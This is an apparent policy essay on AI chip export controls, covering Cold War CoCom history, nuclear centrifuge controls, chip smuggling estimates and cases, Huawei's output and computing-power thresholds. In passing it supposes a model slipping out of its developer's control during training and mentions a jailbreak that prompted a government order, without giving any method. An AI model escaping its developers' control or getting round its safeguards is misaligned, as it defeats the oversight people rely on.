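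Most of these critics would keep some controls. Huang wants "rigorous evaluation and appropriate safeguards" for both open and closed models, which leaves room for withholding a model that fails evaluation. Chatham House does not object to chip controls as such, but notes that the United States will need allies to tighten them and that the Action Plan does not call for global collaboration on AI safety. Someone who accepts all the arguments against controls could still consistently support restricting sales to named armies and weapons programmes, because that doesn't require treating every foreign scientist or country with suspicion. The New Lines Institute adds a practical reason for moderation, which is that countries that want control over their own technology may respond to American pressure by building parallel ties with China.

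### The wrong target

An American company needs no export licence to train the most dangerous model in the world, let its American staff use it or sell it to American customers. This gap comes from the kind of law an export control is, so the objection to it would apply even if enforcement were perfect.

1. An export control governs who receives a system. It sets no standard for whether a company should build the system, how it must test it or what the company may let it do.

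2. Several of the worst dangers need no foreign recipient. A model could slip out of its developer's control during training. An American citizen could use one to design a pathogen, and an American official could use one for unlawful surveillance. Keeping the weights out of China prevents none of this.

3. Success abroad can therefore coexist with failure at home. Suppose controls hold China three years behind, and the leading American laboratory uses those three years to build the next model faster. The policy has achieved strategic denial, and the danger from the laboratory itself is no smaller. It might be greater if the effort to stay ahead makes everyone hurry.

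4. Officials will use the tool they have. BIS can restrict a product with a private letter, while a safety law has to get through Congress. A government worried about a model's safety may therefore treat its worry as a question about foreigners, and may put off writing the law it needs.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic illustrates the fourth premise. According to ChinaTalk, the government apparently acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks work equally well for Americans, but the order restricted access from abroad and by foreign nationals in the United States, because that is what export law covers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had gone live on a Tuesday and was offline for everybody by Friday. The order therefore dealt with the model itself as a side effect of restricting foreign users, and there was no published standard that the company could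 have met beforehand.

A law aimed at the system itself would look more like the compulsory testing that Anthropic proposed that month, which would apply regardless of who the customers were. Sacks opposes that approach. According to Axios, he credits "permissionless innovation" with America's success on the internet and wants the government to address AI's risks in a "targeted way". Sacks would sell more chips abroad and regulate less at home, while Amodei would do the reverse.

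The objection is a reason to stop treating chip controls as a safety policy, not to repeal them. Warren, for example, wants tighter limits on sales to China and also told the December hearing that the country must rein in unlimited AI development. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says the United States should at least consider working with China on AI for the common good, because he expects a new cold war to end badly for all, with no clear winner. The two countries could cooperate and still keep dangerous models from terrorists, and a joint agreement might need some controls to enforce it.

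Supporters of controls can accept most of this and still say that a safety law is not enough. Congress can stop a reckless laboratory in California but not one in Shenzhen, and the more countries have dangerous systems, the more governments have to be persuaded to regulate them. Controls could also make domestic safety laws easier to pass. Chief executives tell Washington that they can't slow down because China will catch up, and a secure lead would weaken that excuse. Amodei's plan depends on combining controls with safety laws.

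Evidence of how much of the danger depends on a transfer abroad would narrow the disagreement. Investigators could start by checking whether any step in each serious incident or near miss would have required an export licence. Export controls have roughly the right target if most cases involved smuggled chips, stolen weights or foreign customers. But if most began with a developer's own staff, a domestic user or a model acting on its developer's computers, governments would need rules on building and running AI, however good their border controls were. Past incidents are an imperfect guide, because a system far more capable than any person could fail in ways that no current system can.

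## Does denial slow a determined rival?

An export control might stop a rival from getting a technology, delay the rival, or make the rival pay more for it. People arguing about whether controls "work" often have different outcomes in mind, and each outcome requires different evidence.

To show that a control stopped a rival, an analyst would have to find that the rival tried for years, still lacks the technology and would otherwise have it. A delay is harder to establish, because outsiders can only see how far behind the rival is. Suppose China gets a certain kind of chip in 2030, four years after the United States. The controls caused two years of that gap if China would otherwise have got the chip in 2028, and none of it if China would have taken until 2030 anyway. Higher costs are the easiest to document, since reporters can ask about the prices smugglers charge, but they lead to a delay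 only if the rival can't or won't pay. In the 1950s, the CIA found that the China differential made goods arrive late and at a premium. This was good evidence of higher costs, but it didn't show that Chinese industry as a whole had developed more slowly.

### The Soviet Union under CoCom

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three lessons from CoCom for the present controls on China: the list of controlled goods grows, the target gets much of the technology anyway, and the allies quarrel.

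Several reasons have been given for the growth of the control list. Soviet civilian factories also supplied the army, so officials struggled to control only military goods. American presidents used export controls to punish unrelated Soviet conduct, such as the trial of the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky. Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet army, which made officials cautious. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops. A longer list means officials must read more licence applications and gives allies more reason to overlook violations.

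The number of items on CoCom's embargo list only partly supports this, because the list also shrank sharply after the Korean War. The lesson fits Washington's behaviour in a crisis better than it fits CoCom's whole history.

The main example of quarrels among allies is the dispute over a Soviet gas pipeline. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies working on the pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts, so the Soviet Union lost very little. Lind and Mastanduno expect cooperation against China to be harder. The Soviet bloc never accounted for more than about 10 per cent of the CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

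Whether denial slows a rival depends most on the rival's access to the technology, and the Soviet Union had many ways to get it. In 1963 the KGB set up a branch called Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers worked on this worldwide, including some sixty at the consulate near Silicon Valley and a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo. They placed agents in Western firms, bribed customs officials and bought goods through dummy companies. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that the intelligence services had acquired about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, some of it openly. American and West German firms also willingly helped build the Soviet Union's most advanced semiconductor plant.

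The Toshiba–Kongsberg case also involved a sale. In 1987 American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had propellers more advanced than any Soviet industry had made before, and so quiet that NATO found the submarines much harder to track. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned company, had broken CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. The machines had gone to a shipyard in Leningrad. Toshiba had turned Soviet buyers down before, but it reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment. France defended its sales partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

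The control had apparently worked until then, since the Soviets probably wouldn't have kept asking Toshiba for machines they could make themselves. But a shipyard needs only a few milling machines, and they cut propellers for years, so one purchase could undo a long period of denial. A single leak is less damaging with AI chips, because a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of them and needs better ones a few years later.

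Despite all this effort, the Soviet Union stayed behind in microelectronics, the basis of modern computing. Using documents from a source code-named Farewell inside Directorate T, the Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But Maurice Mountain, who ran the department's export-control work, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to a lead of only 2–5 years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and both came from a department that wanted strict controls.

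Central planning explains much of the lag. A Soviet manager had a production quota to meet, and stopping the line to try a new process put that quota at risk. Factories had few direct connections with one another, so a plant with a new Western machine might have trouble getting parts or suitable materials. Copying was also so slow that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western companies were using newer technology.

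The Soviets imported Western equipment for their chemical plants. According to the economist Philip Hanson, whose work Lind and Mastanduno rely on, these imports left them dependent on foreign suppliers. At one plant, managers made the British exporters change the instruction "open valve A" to "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". If Soviet industry struggled even with Western equipment and instructions, CoCom can't be the whole reason it struggled with computers.

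Export controls and central planning probably made each other's effects worse. Factories that were bad at absorbing new technology most needed the seller's engineers, and smuggled machines came without them. For the same reason, the Bucy task force had ranked teaching and joint ventures far above plain sales as ways of transferring technology. Because the effects of controls and planning are entangled, it is impossible to attribute a specific share of the Soviet lag to controls. Hanson thought the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Lind and Mastanduno accept that it may have played a part, but consider the Soviet economy's own failings more important. The evidence is consistent with controls adding a delay of unknown length to a lag that would have existed anyway.

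China doesn't have the same weakness. Lind and Mastanduno point out that it supplies about 80 per cent of the world's exported solar cells and of its lithium-ion batteries, after learning much from foreign companies. Those industries are an imperfect guide to chips, because nobody made a comparable effort to deny them foreign equipment. They show that China is very good at using technology it can get, but not how well it manages without technology that others withhold.

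### Centrifuges and the limits of denial

The nuclear export control regimes also faced determined buyers. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the kind of uranium used in bombs. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department, studied how countries had obtained centrifuges since engineers developed the basic machine in the 1960s. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he argues that controlling such technology no longer does much to prevent proliferation.

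Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) summarises his finding that 14 countries did it "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many developing countries could now match. In his account, access to technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s because engineers and workshops in more and more countries became good enough to make the machine, which had changed little. MIT News reports that he also concluded that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped the past programmes. If so, governments should put less effort into guarding parts and more into addressing the reasons states want a bomb.

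An export control can be worth having even if it only delays a rival. A state that needs ten years to develop a centrifuge is less dangerous than one that can order the parts this year, and in those ten years inspectors may find the plant or a new government may cancel the programme. Iraq's secret programme bought dual-use goods abroad to build controlled equipment, which suggests that making everything at home was harder or slower. But a delay helps only if somebody uses the time, and nobody will if the programme stays secret. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, writes that American nuclear experts have disagreed since 1945 about whether to concentrate on supply or demand, and he doubts that Kemp's article will end the argument.

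Kemp's reasoning applies best where the dangerous capability stays the same, since a centrifuge from the 1960s still enriches uranium. It applies less well to a race for the best chips. A Chinese factory that learns in 2026 to match Nvidia's best chip from 2022 has achieved something difficult, but Nvidia has spent those four years improving its chips.

### How many chips get through

Smuggling has given China a large share of its AI computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. It is 90 per cent confident that the true number of H100 equivalents lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

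The range is wide because the researchers had to estimate smuggling that nobody had observed. One of their methods starts with indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or were diverted. The researchers lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. They guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but considered rates from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. If investigators know about 100 smuggled chips, the total is 125 at a detection rate of 80 per cent and 1,000 at a rate of 10 per cent.

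The other method multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each probably sells. Its median estimate is about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 for the diversion-based method.

Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI cites CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000, and another analyst's total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, because the other analyst started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI took much of its dealer method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are probably wrong in the same direction.

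Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of more than $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, though customs records often disagree for innocent reasons. Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China* cites a separate Financial Times report that smugglers brought in $1 billion of Nvidia chips in the three months after the United States tightened controls in 2025.

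These estimates weaken one of Amodei's premises. He argued in January 2025 that a country could hide $1 billion of smuggled chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. In the two largest cases that Epoch AI counts, an H100-equivalent cost roughly $15,000 to $18,000 from the manufacturer. At those prices, 660,000 would be worth about $10 billion to $12 billion, and even the low estimate of 290,000 would be worth more than $4 billion. Smuggling on this scale was noticed, but most of the known chips seem to have left legitimate channels before anyone intervened.

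In the largest case, federal prosecutors accuse several employees of the American manufacturer Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of its servers to a front company that sent servers on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI interprets other passages as implying that at least half of all the diverted servers reached China.

### The Megaspeed allegations

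The other large case is Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, it emerged in 2023 from the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

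Bloomberg later counted at least 136,000 Nvidia processors that Megaspeed had imported since its founding, a figure Epoch AI uses. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. These may be in China, but some could be in storage or with another buyer. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

If Megaspeed kept chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese customers, it may not have broken any rule before November 2026, though BIS now says some such arrangements always needed a licence. Moving the chips into China without a licence would have been smuggling under any interpretation of the rules.

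In mid-November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed over suspected chip export violations. Commerce began looking into the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 (dpa-AFX, *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed or its former chief executive (Business Today, *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Asianet Newsable, *US Launches Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Exports*).

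The New York Times has also claimed that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after Megaspeed was added to the "no sell" list. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If Nvidia is right, the government approved some of these shipments rather than failing to detect smuggling. Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

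### Whether BIS could catch more of them

The Trump administration has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations and says the cases involve billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. Prosecutions may deter some smugglers, but they are slow. Lind and Mastanduno quote a study that found Chinese and Russian buyers could set up a shell company in days, while investigators might need years to uncover what it had done. BIS's agents also have to police machine tools, aircraft parts and everything else on the control list. They need the host government's help to inspect a data centre abroad, which they had in Singapore.

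Inspections can miss smuggling too. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. An inspector can confirm where a server is on the day of the visit, but the owner may move it afterward.

This explains the interest in location checks, including Nvidia's planned verification tool and the tracking requirement some senators want. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the computer and can't be in China. A slow response proves less, since a poor connection also causes delays.

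Such checks would help most by showing BIS where to look. If 2,000 chips in one building stop responding, agents can visit that building first. But the checks can't recover the chips, and a smuggler may find a way to disable or deceive them. They also do nothing about a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, because those chips are where the owner says they are.

### What China makes and what it has

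Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces far less computing power than Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. Epoch's median forecast for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the forecast gap in computing power is larger, at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimate.

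The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which BIS added to the control list in December 2024. Half of Huawei's chips in 2026 probably use slower, more plentiful memory. Epoch AI estimates that another 430,000 chips depend on stockpiled South Korean memory or smuggled memory, and 80,000 more on further smuggled memory. Only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory from Chinese factories. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei might produce around 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia until 2028.

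Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, also can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its transistors are half as densely packed as those in Nvidia's new chips, and Epoch AI expects a gap of about that size until at least 2030.

These figures are the strongest evidence that denial has slowed China, because they link a specific control to a shortage. Huawei wouldn't stockpile and smuggle foreign memory, or design a chip around inferior memory, if a nearby factory could supply enough of the better kind. The shortage raises Huawei's costs and almost certainly reduces its output. But Huawei was behind Nvidia before the memory control, and nobody knows how much memory it could have bought in an open market, where it would have competed with richer customers.

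The effect on buyers depends on what they need the chips for. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for Huawei's best chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on Huawei's chip buys less than a third as much calculating speed as a dollar spent on Nvidia's, but roughly the same memory bandwidth. For work that depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the disadvantage is therefore small on paper, but it is larger in practice because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI called the software for Chinese chips "bug-prone" and expected Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips for training when they could get them.

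There is also some direct evidence of delay, though not much. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, writes that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its models' work on Western hardware. This is only one developer, and the delay might have shrunk as its engineers learned to use the chips.

Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China, counting Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the United States.

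China's share of computing power understates what Chinese companies can use, because it leaves out the chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

China's own import restrictions also account for some of its chip shortage, so attributing all of it to American controls would overstate their direct effect. Before the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, China had imported H20s equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. After Washington relented, Beijing restricted further imports.

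Chris McGuire, a former White House official, concludes from Huawei's low output that the controls should remain, and argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that selling the H200 to China would erode the American lead. Lind and Mastanduno are more impressed by how well Chinese firms have adapted, and suspect that scarcity has made them more inventive. Huawei has indeed adapted by linking 384 of its weaker chips into one system, whereas Nvidia's standard rack has 72. So far, though, the 2026 production figures count against Lind and Mastanduno's view, because linking chips has not made up for the ones Huawei couldn't produce.

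### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese models lag much less than these figures suggest. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and in May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models overall. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

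Suppose computing power were the only thing that mattered. On the figures for chips installed since 2022, China has about a seventh as much as the United States. At Amodei's rough rate, the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year, so a developer with a seventh of the resources would reach the same quality about seventeen months later. The measured gap is far smaller, for several reasons:

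- Training one model takes only part of a country's chips. If the United States has 700 units of computing power, China has 100 and a leading model takes 20, both can train it. China then has 80 units left for experiments and customers, while the United States has 680.
- Followers save effort. They can read published research, see which ideas succeeded and skip some of the failures. They may also train on the answers of better models, a practice called distillation.
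- Chinese developers can use computing power that the national figures miss, by renting chips abroad.
- The tests compare models that outsiders can examine. An American company may have a better model that it hasn't released, and a developer may have tuned its own model to do well on familiar tests.

A country could be only four months behind on the best model but able to run only a seventh as many copies as the leader. The shortage of computing power would matter more than the four-month lag where results depend on running millions of copies, but less where a few copies can do the damage.

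Neither gap shows what would have happened without controls. With unrestricted chips, Chinese developers might have matched or overtaken the American models, or they might have trained much the same models and used the extra chips to serve more customers. The gap in computing power would probably have been smaller but wouldn't have disappeared, because American companies have spent enormous sums on data centres. Critics who cite the four-month gap as evidence that controls failed ignore this comparison, as do supporters who credit controls with China's entire shortfall in chips.

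### Evidence that would settle the question

Huawei's output in 2027 will be a useful test of the memory control. Epoch AI's model projects that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026. If the control is as effective as the model implies, Huawei should then struggle to make many more chips that need this memory until Chinese factories can supply enough of it. If output rises sharply before then, either foreign memory is still getting through or Epoch AI misjudged how much Huawei needs.

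The price of smuggled servers could show the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented computing power. These servers may already sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If the rule stops Chinese companies from renting chips in places like Johor, some of them should turn to smugglers and push that premium up. A falling premium would be harder to interpret, because it could result from plentiful smuggled chips, better Chinese ones, or pressure from Beijing not to buy American.

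Smuggling estimates extrapolate from detected cases, and their weakest number is the guess that a quarter of cases are detected. Checking the locations of a random sample of exported chips would make that guess unnecessary. If 2 per cent of the sample had gone missing, analysts could apply that rate to all exports of the same kind.

The length of the delay is the hardest thing to measure. The best evidence would be Chinese developers' records of which training runs they planned and which of those they postponed or cancelled for lack of chips, compared with similar records from before October 2022. The Farewell documents gave Western governments a view of Soviet technology collection from inside the KGB, but nobody has published anything comparable from inside China's AI companies.

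## Where a technical threshold can be set, and how long it holds

A control on computing power needs a number, because exporters have to know which machines require a licence. As computers get faster and programmers find better methods, the number goes out of date. American officials ran into this problem with supercomputers in the 1990s, and they face it again with AI.

### Licensing computers by speed

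Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of nearly all computers to communist countries. This became impractical because factories in many countries were making millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on models such as the IBM PC-XT. The department still wanted to control the fastest machines, which came from the United States and Japan. The two governments at first kept a list of about ten named computers. In 1991 they replaced it with a speed threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). This history comes from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments.

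Engineers could calculate a computer's MTOPS from its hardware specifications without running a program. The figures below show how far the limit rose. The first two defined a supercomputer for exports generally, and the rest applied to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Date of rule or announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
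| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a nearly thousandfold rise in under eleven years, and five of the seven increases came after the middle of 1999. Ordinary computers were catching up with the limits. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rules, many of them would have needed a licence for export to a civilian buyer in Moscow.

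### Why clusters defeated the limit

The limit applied to each computer separately, but a buyer could link many slower ones into a cluster. The cluster's software splits a problem into parts, gives each computer one part and combines the answers. This works very well for guessing an encryption key, because each computer can try different keys without exchanging data with the others. It works less well when the parts of a calculation keep affecting one another, because the computers then spend much of their time waiting for each other's results.

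By May 1999 engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components, well above the August 2000 export limit of 28,000. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) that the controls were not working. One of the report's examples was a cluster at a research centre in India, a country to which the limit applied.

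Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that computer clusters were harder to operate than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to schedule the work and move data by hand. Federal agencies also disagreed about clusters. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department found that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer, while the State Department maintained that clusters had made such computers impossible to control effectively.

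MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine's performance. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out how quickly data arrived from memory or moved between components. In 1997 experts convened by the Defense Department found that real performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two. The Wassenaar members adopted a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in December 2005. In August 2026 the American regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still required the adjusted peak performance figure on some licence applications for computers.

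### The two-bound test

Goodman and colleagues proposed a way to decide whether to set a limit and where to set it. A control on computers rests on three assumptions: that some important military tasks need a fast machine, that a hostile country has the skills to carry out those tasks, and that governments can keep the machine from that country. If the first and third assumptions hold, a usable limit lies between two speeds.

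The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machine that a hostile country can get regardless of controls, either because it makes such machines or because nobody can track them. A limit below this bound burdens exporters and does little to restrict hostile countries' access to computers. A computer is hard to track if it is small, sells by the thousand through resellers and lets its owner add processors. The study assumed that a computer could no longer be controlled about two years after it went on sale.

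The upper bound is the computing power needed for the least demanding important military task that a hostile country cannot yet do. Goodman and colleagues asked people who did such work for the minimum computing power they needed to get useful results. The minimum often depended on a deadline, because a navy cannot use a forecast of tomorrow's weather that takes three days to compute. If the limit is above this bound, the hostile country can buy what it needs for the task without a licence.

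In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research tasks, including work on acoustic sensors and radar imaging, required at least about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks required at least about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have given up very little control over military uses. But the study projected that the lower bound would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

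The upper bound moves too, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given task, while faster machines make new and more demanding tasks possible. If no such tasks appear, the lower bound eventually rises above the computing power needed for every use worth controlling, and no valid limit is left. The study found that the computing power needed for some uses, including designing a nuclear weapon that would explode, could no longer be controlled. It recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

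Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* and found the controls still viable but much weaker. They found many military uses for fast computers, but few that were extremely important, within a hostile country's abilities, and dependent on a machine that governments could still control.

### How officials used the test

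The 1996 rule set the limit at 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, in line with the study. The limit for military buyers there was 2,000 MTOPS, and officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen a figure well below the speeds described as uncontrollable in the study.

GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) also criticised the study. The report found no empirical evidence for the claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study had not calculated what controlling them would cost, and its estimates of the number of units at which tracking became difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO's own enquiries suggested that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The study had also described only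 American military uses of fast computers, although its sponsors had asked what hostile countries could do with them. Its principal author replied that the government didn't collect enough information to tell.

This second gap mattered more, because the upper bound depends on the buyer. In June 1998, more than two years after the rule took effect, the Energy Department finished a study of how faster computers would affect foreign nuclear programmes. It found that China could benefit most, particularly if a treaty banned nuclear tests. A country starting from nothing could design a simple bomb on personal computers.

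Later increases relied even more on the lower bound. The President's report on the August 2000 increase covered 22 of the 172 military uses an earlier study had identified up to the new limit. In December 2001 the government justified the jump to 190,000 MTOPS by naming ten companies that it said would soon sell computers of that speed. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them was making such a machine by May 2002, and that the forecast had come from the industry. The two-bound test is sound in principle, but companies that wanted a higher limit supplied much of the evidence for the lower bound, and hardly anyone worked out the upper bound.

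### What the AI measures count

BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as follows:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Most of an AI chip's work consists of these operations, and the formula counts each one as two. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. A seller therefore can't get under a limit by quoting the speed at a different bit length.

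Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the silicon that uses advanced transistors. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb gives the limits for the most tightly controlled chips as a TPP of 4,800, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could divide a fast chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, for the buyer to combine. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 10, so it exceeds the second limit.

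Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,400 and an area of roughly 800 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 3, so neither test covered it. The Institute for Progress, which urged BIS to block the H20, says the chip runs trained models 20 per cent faster than the H100, which has more than six times its TPP. The H20 has fast memory, and TPP does not measure memory speed. MTOPS also left it out.

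The November 2026 rule adds up the performance of multiple chips, which the old computer limits did not do for clusters. Its limit of 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP) equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. A cluster of a thousand slower chips is also covered if their combined TPP exceeds the limit.

TPP measures speed, but the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights was based on the total number of operations used in training. It covered unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model above that figure. If 760 H100s averaged 40 per cent of their theoretical speed because they spent time waiting for data, they would together perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and take about ten and a half years to reach 10²⁶. A tenant just under the November limit therefore could not train a model of that size in a useful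 time with today's methods.

### How a training threshold decays

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of the same ability with fewer operations. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of r each year, it takes log 10 ÷ log r years to fall tenfold. That is about 2.1 years if the number falls threefold a year, and about 1.3 years if it falls sixfold.

An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take 10²⁵ by about February 2027 at the slower rate, or by about the end of April 2026 at the faster one. A model with that ability could fall well below the threshold and be just as dangerous. Meanwhile, developers with larger budgets would train more and more models above 10²⁶, including some whose abilities no longer worried anyone.

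The limit on rented chips weakens in the same way. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, then after two years the 760 chips could train in about fourteen months a model that would once have taken them ten and a half years. If it improves sixfold a year, they would need three and a half months.

The true rate is uncertain. Amodei's fourfold annual fall in cost includes gains from better chips, so it doesn't equal the fall in operations needed. The rate may also differ between programming and virology, and a developer that doesn't know the newest methods will see slower gains. Even so, a threshold's life differs by less than a year between a threefold and a sixfold rate. At either rate, revising the threshold every five years would be far too slow.

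Counting training operations also misses some ways to get a better model, such as distillation or letting a finished model work on a problem for longer. This is part of why the H20 matters. The Institute for Progress argues that running models has become central to improving them, so a chip that runs them well can help a developer even if it is slow at the original training.

### The two bounds for AI

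The Stanford test, applied to a single chip, suggests that the American limit is too low. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 implies an average TPP of roughly 9,000 per chip, nearly twice the limit of 4,800, if Epoch used TPP to convert that output into H100 equivalents. China can make such a chip itself, so a licence requirement can't keep it from having one.

But training a frontier model takes many chips, and China's problem is getting enough of them. When the test is applied to quantity, the result depends on the purpose of the control.

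Strategic denial may not require finding a task that needs a fixed minimum of computing power. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia already has more than a hundred times as much computing power as the November limit allows. Another 760 chips in Norway would not let China do anything new, though they would let Chinese companies run more experiments or serve more customers. If the aim is to keep China's total down, a low limit can make sense even though China can already exceed it at home. Whether the limit is worthwhile would depend on how much it reduces that total, rather than on whether it blocks a particular task.

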